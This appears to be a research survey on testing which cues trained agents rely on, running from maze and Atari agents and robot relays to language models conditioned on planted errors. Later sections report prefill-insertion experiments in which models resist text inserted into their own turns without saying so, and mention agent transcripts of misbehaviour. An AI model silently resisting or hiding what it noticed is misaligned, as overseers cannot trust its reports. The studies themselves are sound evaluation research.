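Random actions during training might prevent the problem if a narrow routine causes it. Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones. In Frozen T-Maze, its score on the ice no longer fell after it had learned the best policy. DQN with the small buffer improved in the same way when 10% of its actions stayed random to the end of training. The original schedule had reduced that share to zero after 20,000 steps. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

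The mazes differ in how many mistakes it takes to reach an informative situation, one in which the agent's position and the signal disagree. In Frozen T-Maze, the agent chooses its lane with its first step. If a random action is equally likely to go in any of four directions, 20% noise sends the agent into the wrong lane on that step in 5% of runs, so the network sees such situations regularly.

In Key2Door, the informative situation is being near the door without the key. In a later version of the maze, the agent can only step left or right, and it starts four cells from the cell beside the door, with the key on its other side. If the agent always tries to get the key first, but random steps replace 20% of its actions, it moves toward the key 90% of the time, because half of the random steps also go that way. It would arrive beside the door without the key only if it drifted four cells in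 the wrong direction before reaching the key, which happens in roughly one run in 7,000.

More noise helps surprisingly little. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, estimated how often an agent at the cell beside the door already has the key:

| Chance of choosing the best action at each step | Share of visits beside the door with the key |
|---|---|
| 50% (completely random) | 83.2% |
| 60% | 93.1% |
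| 70% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Even an agent that moves completely at random has the key on most of its visits to the door. Starting the agent beside the door without the key creates the informative situation in every run. The same reasoning applies to testing a finished agent by adding noise. Noise causes small deviations along the whole route, but a suspected shortcut may only be visible in one place that takes a long series of mistakes to reach. An experimenter with a specific cue in mind can put the agent there directly. This requires suspecting the right cue, whereas noise can reveal a problem nobody thought of.

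Noise causes other problems. Enough noise changes which policy is best, because an agent that often stumbles should stay further from danger. Random actions may also be unsafe outside a simulator. Some kinds of noise also create a new dependence on the agent's own past. Atari benchmarks often use "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of the one it chose. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) note in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the game less fully observable, since what happens next depends on the previous action.

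### Changing how the agent learns from rare cases

Suau's 2025 paper proposes a remedy that leaves the maze alone and changes how much the agent learns from each experience. Many training methods, including PPO, make an action more or less likely according to a score. One possible score is the Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation:

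A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

The average V depends only on the part of the state that the agent's representation keeps. If the agent tracks only its location, V averages over visits with and without the key. Suau proves that the advantage then equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all the pairs that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage.

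A randomly moving agent in the cell beside the door has the key on 83.2% of its visits and steps right half the time, so "has the key, steps right" makes up 41.6% of cases. That combination has a Q-value of 1, and the others average 0.477. Its advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305. For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, the same step has an advantage of only 0.006.

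Stepping right without the key has a Q-value of 0 under both policies, but its advantage is −0.695 under the random policy and −0.994 under the better one. Training on Q-values strongly rewards stepping right with the key and does nothing to discourage it without the key, so the network can learn to step right and ignore the key. Training on advantages barely reinforces stepping right with the key, which is common, and strongly penalizes doing so without it, which is rare.

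The choice of score matters in practice because each update uses a limited batch of experiences, which may contain no visits without the key. In theory it shouldn't matter, because subtracting V doesn't change the average update.

Suau trained agents on advantages or Q-values in the same three mazes, again with ten seeds. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and the displaced versions, but those trained on Q-values did poorly in the displaced versions. REINFORCE, a simpler training method, gave similar results.

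This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, where PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspects this is because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard range, which makes the small ones large again. When Suau added this rescaling, the agents no longer did well after displacement. Larger batches partly made up for training on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

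After 100,000 steps in Frozen T-Maze, changing the signal in the network's input affected the agent trained on Q-values almost only at the start, but it affected the agent trained on advantages throughout the maze.

The agent trained on Q-values always took the top lane after a green signal and the bottom lane after a purple one, while the agent trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes. The second agent's lane therefore never became a reliable substitute for the signal, and it is unclear how much of its success came from the smaller updates and how much from the varied experience that resulted. Suau doesn't claim that training on advantages guarantees the right representation, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

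### Signals stored in trails and movements

Evidence from larger environments is mostly indirect. Suau and colleagues cite Atari games without randomness, where a policy can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions, and agents that seemed to track their progress using background clouds or the game's timer. Agents also fail when they start from states that other agents have reached.

Two papers from 2026 show other ways an agent's surroundings or behavior can substitute for memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents without memory to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. In one experiment, agents left a visible trail that slowly faded. An agent with a trail and 256 adjustable weights per action earned at least as much reward as a larger agent without a trail. The comparison covered 30 random starting points for training and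 used only a simple linear learner. Agents with fewer weights also had a smaller field of view, so the trail made up for both limits.

Martin and colleagues trained separate agents with and without the trail. Their result shows that a trail helps agents learn, but not whether a trained agent reads its trail at a given moment. Erasing or moving the trail mid-run would test that, much as the push does for the wall.

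Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, found a stranger case in a larger maze on a 17-by-17 grid. The agent sees an object at the start and later has to choose the matching object at the end of a corridor. To test a system for retrieving old observations, the researchers compared it with an agent that could access only its last three or five inputs. By the time this agent had to choose, those inputs no longer included the first object. It still learned the task, but needed 1.38 million training steps, compared with 0.59 million for the agent with the retrieval system.

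The agent moved differently depending on the object it had seen. In one solution, it turned to the right and back every two steps after seeing one of the objects, so its last few observations always revealed which object it had been. In another, it waited for a time that depended on the object, so the network's internal record of time carried the information. These descriptions are based on the agents' behavior in runs from three seeds, and the researchers didn't disturb the agents to confirm them.

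Pushing the agent to the opposite wall would probably mislead the experimenter here. The agent would keep turning as before and still choose correctly, so the experimenter might conclude that it remembered the object internally. To find the real cue, the experimenter would have to interrupt the turning or hold the agent still until its last few observations no longer contained a turn.

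## Starting an agent in the middle of another agent's episode

Pushing a maze agent to the opposite wall tests one suspected cue. An experimenter who doesn't suspect a particular cue can instead start the agent partway through the task, in a situation another player reached. Then the agent's own earlier actions can't have produced what it sees.

### Memorized Atari games

Researchers first varied the starting point because the software that ran Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, was deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by repeating a fixed list of moves and ignoring the screen.

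*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one so far, with occasional random moves to look for improvements. In the game Asterix, it scored about twice as much as DQN, one of the methods from the maze experiments.

Two common remedies changed only the start of the game. In a no-op start, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps. In a human start, it begins from a state recorded while a person was playing. Machado and colleagues note that the game is still deterministic after either start, and that methods like the Brute still do well.

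They recommend sticky actions instead, with a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action.

| Average score | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

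Sticky actions ruined the Brute's performance but barely affected DQN's. Both algorithms learned under the conditions shown in the table, so it compares ways of learning. To test whether a trained policy is replaying a sequence of actions, an experimenter would have to turn on sticky actions after training.

Sticky actions became common, but not universal. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turns them on by default and reports that they usually lower scores, but that Rainbow, a newer method, still outperforms DQN. *First return, then explore* (2020) observes that many papers still used no-op starts, and tests its own agent with both no-op starts and sticky actions.

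Sticky actions disturb an agent only slightly. An Atari agent typically chooses an action for four frames at a time, and the chance that the previous action lasts through all four is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Most moves take effect at once, and the rest are usually only a frame or so late. These delays break a memorized sequence but seldom take the agent far from its usual path. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found more generally that adding randomness doesn't necessarily prevent or detect overfitting, where an agent does well only in the conditions it trained on.

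### Taking over from a stranger

Relay evaluation moves the agent much further from the states its own actions would produce. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one trained agent control a simulated robot for a while, then handed the robot to a separately trained agent.

The researchers used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, for a total of 160 agents. Each agent produced 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 runs with the highest reward and picked five states from each. Every other agent for that robot then had to continue from those states for 500 steps. An agent failed if the robot fell over or otherwise left the range that the simulator counts as healthy.

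Some of these states might have been hopeless for any agent. To check, the researchers measured how often the agents that had produced the states failed when they continued from them. The table compares this reference rate with the failure rate for strangers from the same algorithm that differed only in their random seed.

| Failures, own states → strangers' states | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
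|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% | 0.1% → 77.0% |
| Walker | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% | 0.6% → 76.2% |
| Hopper | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% | 0.0% → 39.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% | 1.3% → 3.8% |

The humanoid was the hardest to take over, and the ant, which can hardly fall over, was the easiest. Individual agents differed a lot, and the humanoid average of 38.0% for SAC has a spread of 33.9 percentage points. "Robust PPO" refers to two variants that train agents to withstand small errors in their observations. This training helped little when agents started from another agent's state.

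Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent ran with its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to bring the robot into its own posture without losing balance. Most failures came early. When one SAC agent took over from another, 30.7% of relays failed within 100 steps and 38.0% within 500. A plot of the states that six humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

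### Training from old states

The researchers also developed a training method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, that produces agents that handle relays better. About 90% of training episodes begin from a state the agent reached earlier in training, and these episodes last at most 100 steps. The method stores only states that led to high reward over the next 50 steps. Before each such episode, it draws five stored states and starts from the one where the agent's network predicts the least future reward, because low predictions tended to accompany failure.

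For SAC humanoids, this reduced failures in relays from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 5.8%, and in relays from robust PPO agents from 83.8% to 25.2%. Failures from the ordinary start didn't rise (0.62% before, 0.45% after). Training from the states of 16 other SAC agents helped less, lowering the relay failure rates to 13.2% and 58.1%. Using only one other agent made relays worse.

An agent's habits change during training, so its old states include postures it no longer uses. DQN benefited from a large store of old experience in the mazes for a similar reason. But storage alone did little here. SAC with an unlimited store still failed in 34.1% of relays from other SAC agents, so the agents apparently needed to act from the old states again. After taking over, an agent trained from its old states still moves the robot into its one preferred posture, but it has learned to get there safely.

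### What a fall can and can't show

Lan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have memorized actions for a limited number of states instead of learning general skills such as balance. The falls don't establish this, because an agent could have learned to balance well around one posture and still fall when it starts far from that posture.

A relay removes the agent's influence on its situation, but it also puts the agent somewhere unfamiliar, and either change could cause the failure. Suppose a driving model takes over with the brake light off, just as a pedestrian steps out, and doesn't brake. It may rely on the light, or it may watch for pedestrians but be confused by an unusual speed or position in the lane. The maze push was easier to interpret because the agent without memory chose the wrong branch far more often than chance, which suggested that it relied on its position. When a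 robot falls over, the fall alone doesn't show which change caused it.

The failure rate also depends on which agents supply the starting states. When the states came from SAC humanoids trained with randomly varied settings, SAC test agents failed in 16.6% of relays instead of 38.0%, perhaps because some of those humanoids ran more slowly.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a version of the relay, which they called agent swaps. They used a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by tracing the line segments of a grid. They warned that a state from another player differs from the agent's own states in several ways at once, so a researcher can't tell which difference caused a failure. They therefore built a copy of the game in which they could change one thing at a time. In one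 example, filling in a single segment before the agent started cut its reward to about a tenth, although the agent was no further from finishing the level.

Changing one thing shows what the agent is sensitive to, but the changed situation can still be unfamiliar to the agent. No game it had played could begin with a segment filled in.

### Switching one event in the agent's own states

A stricter design uses states that the agent itself visits. The experimenter picks a moment s from one of the agent's own runs and restores it twice, including the agent's memory. The event happens in one copy and not in the other, and everything else stays the same. For the lever and the alarm, the quantity of interest is

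Δ(s) = P(retreat | s, do(alarm on)) − P(retreat | s, do(alarm off)).

Starting each policy at two moments in another agent's episode, one at the left wall and one away from it, is enough to tell policies R, L and X apart, just as suppressing and injecting alarms was earlier.

If the state came from another agent's episode, both copies would be equally unfamiliar to the agent. The subtraction would cancel some of the resulting clumsiness, but an agent that is already falling may not react to an alarm it would normally heed. Using the agent's own states avoids this problem, except where the alarm has always been on or always been off in the situation being tested. If the alarm has followed every press, for example, a silent alarm at the wall is new to the agent however the experimenter produces it, though the design limits the novelty to that one variable.

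Robotics researchers began using closely related designs in 2026. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy control a simulated robot arm and recorded its actions. They replayed those actions from the same start until the arm came near an object. They then changed one thing, such as the object's position or the camera angle, and let the policy continue. Across 8,000 pairs of runs with and without the change, all fourteen policies succeeded less often with it, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

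This loss combines the effect of the changed scene, which may be harder in itself, with the effect of being interrupted. In *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), the robot carries out five instructions in a row, and a third run separates the two effects by having the same change already in place when the affected instruction begins, after an identical history. Across ten policies, changes to what the robot sees lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were there from the start of the instruction. For changes that moved objects or disturbed the robot, the timing made no detectable difference.

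To explain the 5.4 points, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the scene changed. Every policy then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than when it carried on without the reset, probably because a robot halfway through a movement has less left to complete while its view is corrupted.

The arm's path shows more clearly than the success rate whether a policy detected the event, because a robot can detect that a block has moved and still drop it. After the target block moved, the gripper turned toward the new position within a few steps, even in runs that failed. The gripper passed through the old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs, so in most of them the policy had reacted to the move.

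Loading a saved state in this simulator can shift things by up to a centimeter, so Pakdamansavoji replayed every run from the beginning. As a control, the benchmark includes runs that go through the whole procedure without changing anything. Of 293 such runs, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

The time limit can distort the comparison too. A rewound robot had already used some of its 360 steps. One policy appeared to do 12.4 points worse when rewound than when it had the change from the start, but the gap fell to 1.3 points when both runs had the same number of steps.

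### Resetting the world and resetting the memory

The rewind moved the arm and reset the memory together, so it can't show which one mattered. The robots in the relay study had no memory, so restoring the body restored everything. For an agent with memory, the experimenter has to decide separately what happens to the world and to the memory.

| World | Memory | What the combination tests |
|---|---|---|
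| Continues | Continues | Whether the restoring procedure itself changes anything |
| Continues | Cleared | Whether the agent needs something only its memory holds |
| Continues | Replaced with the memory of a different past | Whether the content of the memory steers the choice |
| Returns to the start | Kept | Whether the memory holds something useful for a second attempt |
| Returns to the start | Cleared | Whether the environment has kept a trace of the first attempt |

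The last combination is a check on the environment. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that a fixed policy with a cleared memory must choose actions with the same probabilities whenever its observations are the same. If its average behavior differs on the second attempt, the environment must be responding differently, for instance because the first attempt left a lever jammed.

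The simplest way to test whether an agent uses its memory is to clear it without resetting the environment. If the memory is cleared at the junction of the T-maze, an agent that reads its position would still choose correctly, while one that relies on remembering the signal would have to guess. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) reports a similar test on agents that control robots of different shapes. The agents performed poorly while their memory was held at zero for the first 100 steps, then recovered fully once it was allowed to update.

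When an agent fails after its memory is cleared, the memory may have held only the time, since an agent with a blank memory can't tell how far into the episode it is. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) controls for this by training agents that have no memory but receive the current time as an input. If they do as well as the agents with memory, the advantage of memory may come from keeping time.

The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) moved through simulated houses and sensed only their own motion, yet reached the goal 95.1% of the time. After an agent had finished, the researchers gave its memory to a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent did far better than it would have without the memory and took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours, so the memory contained information about the layout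 of the house. This result doesn't show how the first agent used that information, because a different network was reading it. To study that, the researchers limited the first agent's memory to its most recent observations. With only the latest observation, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

Replacing the memory is more informative than clearing it, because we can predict which wrong choice it should cause. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) studied simulated robots that take a block from a tray and later must return it to the same tray. By then both candidate trays are empty and the robot's current input is the same whichever tray the block came from, so only the memory can indicate the right one.

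In the middle of ordinary runs, the researchers replaced the robot's memory with one from a run in which the block came from the other tray. Two policies each then went to the other tray in all 48 trials. When the researchers put the robot's own history back by the same procedure, the policies succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 trials, so the procedure did little harm.

They also measured single decisions by comparing the actions a policy chose when given each of two memories. The action changed with the memory in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the right tray with both memories on every repetition in only 20 of them. In a second task, the action changed in all 24 pairs by about the same amount, yet the robot headed for the same tray with either memory. An experimenter who only checked whether the action changed would have concluded that memory guided the choice of tray in both tasks.

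The comparisons had to use the same random seed for both memories. In a test on a physical two-armed robot, changing the seed altered the planned joint angles by 0.0674 radians on average, while swapping the memory altered them by only 0.0076.

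## Language models that see their own earlier mistakes

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and chooses each one based on its context, which is all the text it has received so far. In a conversation or an agent's task, the context normally includes the model's own earlier replies, because the software sends them back at every turn. If the model gives a wrong answer at turn 12, that answer is in its context at turn 13.

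Models often do worse late in a long task. By then the context contains more of their mistakes, but it also contains more text, and long inputs alone can make a model less accurate. A drop in accuracy in on-policy transcripts could therefore come from either the mistakes or the length.

Comparing runs at the same turn holds the amount of text roughly constant, but differences in difficulty can still confound the comparison. Suppose half the runs are hard, with a 10% chance of an error at every turn, and half are easy, with a 2% chance. Past errors have no effect. By turn 100, a hard run has made about ten errors and an easy run about two. The runs with more past errors go wrong five times as often at turn 100, but only because they are harder.

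Differences in difficulty between runs can also hide a real effect of past mistakes. According to the forum post *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, the fitted failure rate of AI agents falls over the course of a task. In the made-up example, if the first error ended a run, the error rate among the remaining runs would fall from 6% at turn 1 to about 3% at turn 21, because most of the hard runs would have ended. So a falling failure rate doesn't show that past mistakes are harmless.

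### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

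The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate would also make long flawless runs rare. At 99% accuracy per turn, only half of runs would be flawless after 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on, so new mistakes were becoming more likely.

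To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. Then they compared accuracy at turn 100. The histories all have about the same length, and the difficulty of a run can't influence how many errors it contains. In Pearl's notation, the experiment measures

P(error at turn 100 | do(share of past errors = r)).

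Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Past mistakes can't explain that loss, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the context. When they planted more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models train largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

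Larger models could keep an accurate total for many more turns, but planted errors still affected them. The effect grew with model size and also appeared in much larger models that answered without reasoning first.

Reasoning made a big difference for Qwen3 models. When they worked through a problem in writing before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards solving the task instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently.

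Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step wasn't enough to stop them from doing worse after a history with errors. The researchers had to include the earlier reasoning in these histories, because models that saw only answers soon gave only answers themselves, despite instructions to reason.

Another remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. This improved accuracy, and it works here because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier turns. But it shortens the history as well as removing mistakes, so the improvement could come from either change. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a similar test on conversations, which replaces each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and has the model write its final reply again. This also shortens the history, so the researchers test the effect of length separately.

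*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) extends the question to errors within a single long answer. The researchers varied whether the earlier parts of the answer were correct, but estimated the effect of length only by statistical adjustment. They concluded that length matters but is not the main reason errors cascade.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning explains failures in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled it. But labels on finished transcripts can't establish a cause. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its earlier actions, or it may be unable to come up with a better one. The running-sum task also has no environment for a mistake to damage, as *Cleaning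 an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out.

### Irrelevant text and a lost count

Turn accuracy treats an answer as either right or wrong, although the model has to look up a value, remember the last total and add. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored different abilities separately in a 400-step task. At each step the model receives a record with a code and two numbers. It replies with a count of the records so far, the code and the sum of the two numbers. If it has seen the code before, it reports a duplicate instead of the sum. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and the model saw its own earlier answers throughout.

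In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted. Errors in the code and the sum showed no clear rise. Recognizing duplicates became harder, and the error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of this rise comes from the design, since a code can reappear after 300 steps only late in a run. The model missed codes repeated from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often late in a run than early. But it reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

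Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record and removed the block from the history once the model had replied. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Errors in the code and the sum didn't clearly increase. On the second machine, they occurred in 0.58% of the relevant steps with the block and 0.77% without it.

The block made the input only about 14% longer at step 100. Undisturbed runs soon passed that length without miscounting, so length alone can't explain the failures. A list of the codes seen so far also made the model lose count in every run, so the text didn't have to be irrelevant. Perhaps the block disrupts counting by separating the last count from the place where the model writes the next one, though Serval doesn't establish the mechanism.

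Sinha and colleagues attributed the loss that remained with error-free histories to long context in general. These results refine that conclusion. In Serval's task, a long context did little harm to the count, while a small amount of extra text in the current message ruined the count but had little effect on the sum.

Serval also planted a single error in the history by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's answers around step 100. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the model's count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. When every new message also stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

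After the planted error, the model kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number. Its later answers would all be right by turn accuracy, even though none would match the true count. This persistence of one error differs from self-conditioning, in which past errors make new ones more likely. The two findings are compatible, since Serval planted one error among about a hundred answers and Sinha and colleagues planted many.

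### What models copy from a failed attempt

*Contextual Drag* supports the view that seeing errors leads a model to repeat those particular errors, rather than just making it less accurate in general. Across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect persisted even when the model was told that the attempt was wrong or successfully checked the attempt itself.

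*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a narrower case in which small language-model agents call a tool, see the call fail and then repeat it. The researchers kept the failed call the same and changed only how the transcript recorded the failure. Rewriting the error message had almost no effect on the chance of repetition, but adding a second copy of the call increased it. The cue that matters most is therefore the text of the call rather than the failure. This resembles the copycat problem in driving, except that here the previous action appears word for word in the context.

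### The same error from a different source

Chat software labels each piece of text with its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model treats an error differently when the label changes. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's written reasoning as if it were the model's own, and asked the model to check its work. In other versions they kept the request the same but repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.

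The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks for each. Another language model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Replies that rejected the false claim | Own thought only | Also from the user | Also from a calculator | Also from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
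| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |

At least one outside label significantly raised the rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. The most effective label varied between models and problems.

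The outside versions show the claim twice, which might draw attention to it. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 percentage points. Marking off the repeated claim with a neutral tag that named no source raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 16.7% to 40.0%, compared with 70.0% for the memory label. So a little under half of the gain came from presenting the claim as a separate item, and the rest from the label.

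These rates only measure whether a model points out an error. The models often recalculated silently and gave the right answer, and the labels made no significant difference to final accuracy. An analyst who reads a transcript with a silent correction could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had accepted the error.

In another test, the source of a claim did affect the answer. Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and added a false claim. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared as the model's own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source, such as memory. When told to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted claims from memory 70% of the time.

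The main experiment probably overstates the usual gap, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks in which the model had already failed to correct the claim when it was presented as the model's own thought. In a small check on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, every reply rejected the claim regardless of its label. This fits the finding that reasoning protects against self-conditioning, but the results for Qwen3-30B show that reasoning doesn't always remove the difference between sources.

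*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes models' failure to correct their own errors as a blind spot and traces it partly to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so models see few mistakes followed by corrections. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results can give models experience correcting their mistakes.

Chen and colleagues supplied every false claim themselves, including those labeled as the model's own thoughts. Their experiment shows that the label matters, but it doesn't show how a model treats an error it made itself.

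### Signs that someone else wrote the history

A model may respond differently to text it wrote than to other text, even when both are labeled as its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers as if it had written them. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Overall, entropy was three to four times lower on text a model had written itself. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with size. G. and Lindsey traced part of it to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was.

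This complicates the running-sum result, because the model would usually have written a correct total itself but not a wrong one. As the share of planted errors rises, the history also looks less like the model's own work. The experiment separates the effect of errors from that of length, but not from that of unfamiliar text. Larger models were more sensitive to planted errors, which fits either explanation, since they also distinguish their own text more strongly. An experimenter could reduce the problem by sampling many answers from the model and planting the wrong ones.

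Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether someone had inserted text into their side of a conversation. They used questions on which a model had a consistent preference, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games, and inserted an argument for the other choice into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. With the most effective prompting, it recognized 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

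The models could also resist inserted text without reporting it. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted choice in 28% of cases while still claiming the text as its own. Across all the models, recognition and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model recognized the insertion, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it resisted. An experimenter therefore can't rule out a distorted result just because the model didn't notice the insertion. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues) also reports that models rarely mention tampering unless asked.

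Longer agent transcripts gave less consistent results. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted histories in which an agent had misbehaved, but Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of the model itself misbehaving in this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded.

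The testing software had also added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and the attribution rates changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

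## Editing an agent's history and its world separately

When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history, only text changed. A tool-using agent's mistake usually changes something besides text. If an agent saves the wrong address for a customer, the database now holds that address, and the agent's context has a new line with the command and the database's reply. Either could affect what the agent does next, since the model rereads the line at every step and the agent may look up the address.

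The agent's record is everything in its context: the task, its earlier actions, its written reasoning and its tools' replies, called receipts. Its world consists of the files, database rows and other things that its actions can change.

On-policy rollouts rarely separate an agent's history from its world, because the same action produces both. In 75 attempts at tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, an agent made 72 successful database changes, and the database contained all 72. None of these runs has a success receipt without the change. On another benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, the world held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed in 393 of the 1,074 runs where agents declared the task finished. Even in those 393 runs, the history and the world agreed about which value the agent had stored.

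Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, report these counts and a way to break the link. They stop an agent partway through a task, save its state, restore it as often as they like, edit either the record or the world, and let a language model continue. In Pearl's notation, they measure

P(success | do(record = r), do(world = w)).

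### Checking that a restored state is exact

The comparison requires restored copies that behave like the original. Restoring a saved state in a robot simulator can shift objects slightly, and the CALVIN-MAX experiments had to allow for this. A software agent's state looks easier to copy, because the experimenter can save all the data and confirm that the copy is identical.

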